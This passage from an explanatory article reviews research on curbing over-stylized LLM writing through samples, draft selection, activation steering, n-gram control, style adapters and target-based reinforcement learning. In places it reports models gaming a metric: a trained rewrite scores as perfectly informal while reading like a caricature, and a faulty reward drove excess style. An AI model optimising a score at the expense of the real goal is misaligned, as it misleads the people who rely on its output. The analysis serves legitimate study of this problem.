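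A second classifier tested whether each imitation and the original text had the same author. It attributed 64 percent of GPT-4o's Reddit posts and 19 percent of its blog posts to the original author, although the attribution score was higher for blogs. Because the two measures rank Reddit posts and blogs in opposite order, they don't clearly show which kind of writing the model imitates better.

Increasing the number of samples from two to ten barely changed the scores. Choosing samples on the same subject as the new text made the imitations worse. For Enron emails, the average attribution score of three models fell from 69 to 36. Wang and colleagues suggest that a narrow selection shows less of an author's range, so varied samples would probably work better.

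These results don't show that samples reduce excess, because a model could raise its attribution score by exaggerating an author's most recognizable habits. The study also measured how far each text's features were from the author's usual ones, and samples brought the texts closer. This is better evidence, because exaggeration would increase the distance. But using too little of a feature would also increase it, so samples may have corrected underuse rather than excess. Samples can also increase excess, as Nudo and colleagues found when adding a user's tweets to the prompt pushed several models' emoji use far above the human rate.

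### Choosing among several drafts

A user can also generate several drafts from the same prompt and keep one, but whether this reduces over-stylization depends on how the user chooses. Suppose human speeches of a given length contain 3 questions on average, and a model's four drafts contain 4, 6, 9 and 11. Choosing the draft closest to the human average gives the one with 4 questions, but choosing the most "engaging" draft might give the one with 11.

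In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) tested selecting rewrites by how close they came to a target. Models rewrote news articles, Reddit posts, plot summaries and passages from novels, following requests such as "much more formal" or "slightly longer". Simple formulas scored each text from 0 to 1 for reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length.

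The *steering error* is the distance between the text the user wanted and the text the model wrote. Picture a chart with reading difficulty running from left to right and formality from bottom to top. The source text has a difficulty of 0.2 and a formality of 0.4. The user wants a difficulty of 0.5 and no change in formality, but the model's text has a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.7. It is 0.1 too far to the right and 0.3 too high, so

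steering error = √(0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.32

The error has two parts. *Miscalibration* is doing too much or too little of what the user requested, and *side effects* are changes the user didn't request:

miscalibration = error in the requested direction / requested change = 0.1 / 0.3 ≈ 0.33

side effects = unrequested change / total change = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6

Over-stylization is a kind of miscalibration, but this measure doesn't distinguish it from the opposite error. If the text's difficulty had been 0.4 instead of 0.6, miscalibration would still be 0.33. Chang and colleagues don't report overshoot and undershoot separately. They also count every change larger than 0.5 as "much", which can hide an extreme overshoot.

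Across 2,048 requests, median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for the 70B version. A better prompt lowered the 8B model's median to 0.444. This prompt included specific suggestions, such as using fewer contractions, and left out a warning not to change anything else. Chang and colleagues call prompt wording ineffective because the side effects remained severe. But for a user who mainly wants the right amount of one trait, changing the prompt worked as well as switching to a model almost nine times the size.

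Selecting the best of several drafts also lowered steering error. Llama 3.1 8B's median error was 0.404 with the best of four drafts, compared with 0.429 for a single draft from GPT-4.1. Each further doubling of the number of drafts lowered the error by at most 0.031, so a few drafts are usually enough.

However, the researchers chose the drafts with the same formulas they used to judge the result, which biases the test in favour of selection. A user who keeps the speech with the fewest questions may get the one with the most appeals. The test also didn't include rhetorical devices or compare the rewrites with human ones. It shows that selection can bring a text closer to a target, but whether that reduces excess in a speech is untested.

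### Adjusting the strength directly

*Activation steering* changes the numbers that a model computes internally while it writes. Researchers collect pairs of answers with the same meaning, one in the desired style and one in ordinary language. They measure how these numbers differ between the two, then add a multiple of the difference to them as the model generates text. The method requires access to the model's weights, but no further training.

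DRESS, a method that Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dressing Up LLM*, introduced, also adapts the strength to the text. It finds several directions in which the two styles differ and sets a strength for each:

strength = λ × (1 + γ) × β

Here β is the average difference between the styles in that direction, and λ is a general setting the researcher chooses. The value of γ ranges from −1 to 1 and depends on how the model's current activity compares with the average for the desired style. The method is meant to push harder toward the style when the text lacks it and more gently when the text has enough. This could help prevent over-stylization, but 1 + γ can't fall below zero, so the method can't reduce the style in text that already has too much of it; it can only stop adding more.

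Ma and colleagues tested it on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the styles of Shakespeare in English and the novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* in Chinese. On the Chinese test, overall quality improved and then fell as they raised the steering strength λ from 1 to 5, because strong steering damaged meaning and fluency.

The style score can't show whether a model overdoes a style, because it is only the share of answers that a classifier recognizes as the target style. For Shakespeare, that share was 99.5 percent with DRESS and 98 percent with a prompt containing three samples. Two of the printed Shakespearean answers begin with "Verily", and one contains "thou presenteth", where the correct form is "presentest". The model seems to add archaic endings indiscriminately, but nobody has compared how often it uses them with how often they appear in the plays.

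*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* describes a steering method with seven settings, and those below the middle weaken a trait. Someone who wants to tone down an overdone speech would want these lower settings, but the study doesn't compare the results with human writing.

Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, tried a simpler control. An *n-gram model* counts which tokens tend to follow one another in a set of texts, such as *Don Quixote*. As a language model writes, the method changes its score for each possible next token:

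new score = old score + λ × weighted sum of the n-gram model's log-probabilities

With TinyLlama, only a λ of 0.1 helped. It lowered the output's perplexity under the *Don Quixote* n-gram model by 25 percent, so the output fitted the novel's word patterns better. Simply telling the model to write like Cervantes lowered the perplexity by 77 percent. No setting helped with news headlines or research abstracts. At higher settings the text broke down. At 0.4, one story kept returning to the rain on the narrator's skin, and at 0.6 it became a film script in which a character repeatedly says "You're welcome".

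Ahmed blames the n-gram model's short context of one or two previous tokens. The formula may be a bigger problem. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, and the method doesn't change the scores of tokens missing from its tables. As described, it therefore penalizes the tokens that *Don Quixote* does use in a given context. This would explain why stronger steering made the output share fewer words with the texts it was supposed to imitate. A corrected version might work better, but the results from this one provide no evidence that it reduces stylistic excess.

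### Fine-tuning on texts in the style

Training on human speeches would show a model how often speakers really use each device. Retraining all of a large model's weights is expensive, so developers often train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, and leave the original weights alone. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the change to a large table of weights W is the product of two much thinner tables:

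new W = W + A × B

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. A could have 8 columns and B could have 8 rows, for a total of 65,536 weights, or 0.4 percent as many.

Liu, Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Customizing Large Language Model Generation Style using Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, trained adapters for ten classic authors on the base version of Llama 2 7B, a method they call StyleTunedLM. A classifier recognized the intended author in 88 percent of the resulting texts, compared with 69 percent when the base model instead had five samples in its prompt and 26 percent when the chat version had only the author's name.

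The adapters needed a lot of text. With about 4,000 tokens of an author's work, the classifier was right 11 percent of the time, barely better than guessing among ten authors. Accuracy rose to 44 percent with 28,000 tokens and 81 percent with 56,000 (roughly 40,000 words).

Names probably accounted for some of the classifier's accuracy. When the researchers stopped the adapter from learning people's names, the classifier's accuracy for Jane Austen fell from 100 to 76 percent on prompts designed to elicit names. Liu and colleagues describe the effect of this change on style as minimal.

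They also compared word choice with the authors' own, and the adapters had the smallest average error, at 1.39. The prompt with five samples had an error of 3.80, compared with 2.67 for the chat model given only the author's name. So texts can be easier to recognize as an author's yet further from the author's real vocabulary, as a caricature would be. The difference between the base and chat models could also explain this result.

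A base model with a style adapter is still bad at following instructions, so Liu and colleagues merged the style adapter with a second adapter trained on instructions. When they raised the style adapter's weight from 0.8 to 1 for Virginia Woolf, the output's similarity to her writing rose from 0.59 to 0.70. Lowering that weight might tone down an overdone style, but they didn't test this.

Ramu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *StyleAdaptedLM*, trained the adapter on a base model and then added it to the instruction-tuned version of the same model:

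merged weights = instruction-tuned model's weights + adapter's changes

They compared this with other methods, including averaging the weights of a style-trained base model and an instruction-tuned model. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over five styles, including a news site's and an Enron employee's. Instruction-following is the score on IFEval, the test with rules that a program can check. The style score, out of 1, reflects how reliably a classifier recognized the target style.

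| Method | Instruction-following (%) | Style score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 77.1 | – |
| Samples in the prompt, about 3,500 tokens | 62.4 | 0.97 |
| Samples in the prompt, about 7,000 tokens | 60.3 | 0.97 |
| Adapter trained on the instruction-tuned model | 58.8 | 0.92 |
| Averaged weights | 69.8 | 0.94 |
| Adapter trained on the base model, then merged | 72.0 | 0.95 |

The samples gave the highest style score but lowered instruction-following by about 15 points, while the merged adapter lowered it by only 5. A model that has become worse at following instructions may also ignore a stylistic limit such as "ask at most two questions".

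*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) provides the best evidence that retraining can reduce stylistic excess. Professionally trained writers and three chat models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors. Twenty-eight readers with graduate training in creative writing compared the passages without knowing who had written them. When the models had only instructions and samples, the readers strongly preferred the human writers' passages. The researchers then fine-tuned a ChatGPT model separately on the complete works of each of 30 of the authors. After this, the readers judged the model's passage closer to the author's style than the human writer's 74 percent of the time, and better written 58 percent of the time.

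Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 97 percent of the passages from prompted models but only 3 percent of those from fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, stylistic features, especially clichés, explained about 16 percent of the link between a passage's detection score and the expert readers' dislike of it, but afterwards they explained almost none. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) suggests the experts changed their minds because fine-tuning had removed clichés, awkward phrasing and "overly ornamental language".

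This is consistent with a reduction in excess but doesn't measure it. The small role of clichés after fine-tuning is hard to interpret because so few passages were still detectable. Clichés may also be part of the models' default style, so removing them doesn't show that a model has stopped exaggerating an author's habits. Testing that would require counting those habits in the original books and in both sets of imitations.

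Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author. Among these authors, more training text didn't noticeably increase readers' preference for the model's writing.

### Rewarding distance from a target

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to reach a target in a single draft. Chang and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, using only reading difficulty and formality. During training, the reward was higher when the steering error was smaller. They then tested the model on 1,024 requests about new texts, each of which called for a change in one trait and none in the other. These are the averages:

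| Method | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft, before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 drafts, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| One draft, after training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Unlike a reward for more style, a reward for hitting a target falls when the model goes too far. Suppose people ask three questions in a speech and the reward is −(number of questions − 3)². A speech with three questions gets 0 and one with eight gets −25, so training pushes a model that asks eight questions to ask fewer. A reward of one point per question would push it to ask even more. Removing a faulty reward, as OpenAI did with the goblins, only ends the pressure for more style. An entropy penalty encourages variety but doesn't set a target for any stylistic device.

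In this experiment, though, the training probably corrected undershoot more than overshoot. A model that returns the source text unchanged has a miscalibration of 1, and the model averaged 0.986 before training. It copied the source word for word in 13 percent of cases before training and in none afterwards.

A target also works only as well as the score used to measure it. When asked to make a news story about a singer "much more informal", the trained model wrote that the singer was "totally getting roasted on Twitter" and had been "all like super angry". The formality score is based on counts of parts of speech, and adverbs and interjections lower it. Together they rose from about 4 percent of the words to 22 percent. The score fell below the bottom of the scale, where extra slang makes no difference, and all of the remaining steering error came from a rise in reading difficulty. The text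 therefore counted as a perfect match for informality, although many readers would call it a caricature. A better reward would cover several stylistic devices, take its targets from human writing and keep falling as the exaggeration gets worse.

Training towards a target can also leave a model short of it. In *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, Kim and Khalid (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to express requested levels of emotion, from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). The model generated several answers to each request, and training favoured those closer to the target. Kim and Khalid then measured the model's *gain*, which is how much the emotion in its answers changes for each unit of change in the request. A gain of 1 is ideal, and a higher one means that the model exaggerates differences. The trained model's gain was only 0.26.

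Kim and Khalid attribute this to the candidate answers. Few were strongly emotional, even when the request was, so training had few such answers to favour. Using more extreme targets and a larger, more random set of candidates raised the gain to 0.40.

The same problem could arise when the aim is less style. If every draft of a speech has at least eight questions, neither selection nor training of this kind can favour a draft with three. Adding human speeches to the candidates might help. Gain would also help measure rhetorical style, but it isn't enough on its own, because a model that over-stylizes every text by the same amount would still have a gain of 1.

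### Choosing a remedy

Most users can only give the model writing samples or generate extra drafts and choose among them. Training an adapter makes more sense for a company that needs one style every day and has plenty of good human-written examples. Reinforcement learning is worth the expense only if the developer has a scoring method that detects exaggeration.

| Remedy | Data needed | Cost | Sign of failure |
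|---|---|---|---|
| Writing samples | A few varied human texts of the right kind | A longer prompt | The model copies phrases from the samples or ignores other instructions |
| Choosing among drafts | The human average for each device | Generating and scoring each draft | Every draft is far above the average, or another device becomes more common |
| Activation steering | Pairs of answers in the two styles, and access to the model's weights | Setting up the method, but no training | The meaning changes or the text becomes less fluent |
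| N-gram control | A large text in the style, and access to the model's token scores | Very little computing | The text repeats itself or stops making sense |
| Style adapter | About 40,000 words or more, going by Liu and colleagues | A median of $81 per author for Chakrabarty and colleagues | Names from the training texts turn up, or the model ignores instructions |
| Reinforcement learning towards a target | Human targets, a reliable score and a few thousand requests | About a day and a half on four graphics processors for Chang and colleagues | The score improves while the text reads like a caricature |
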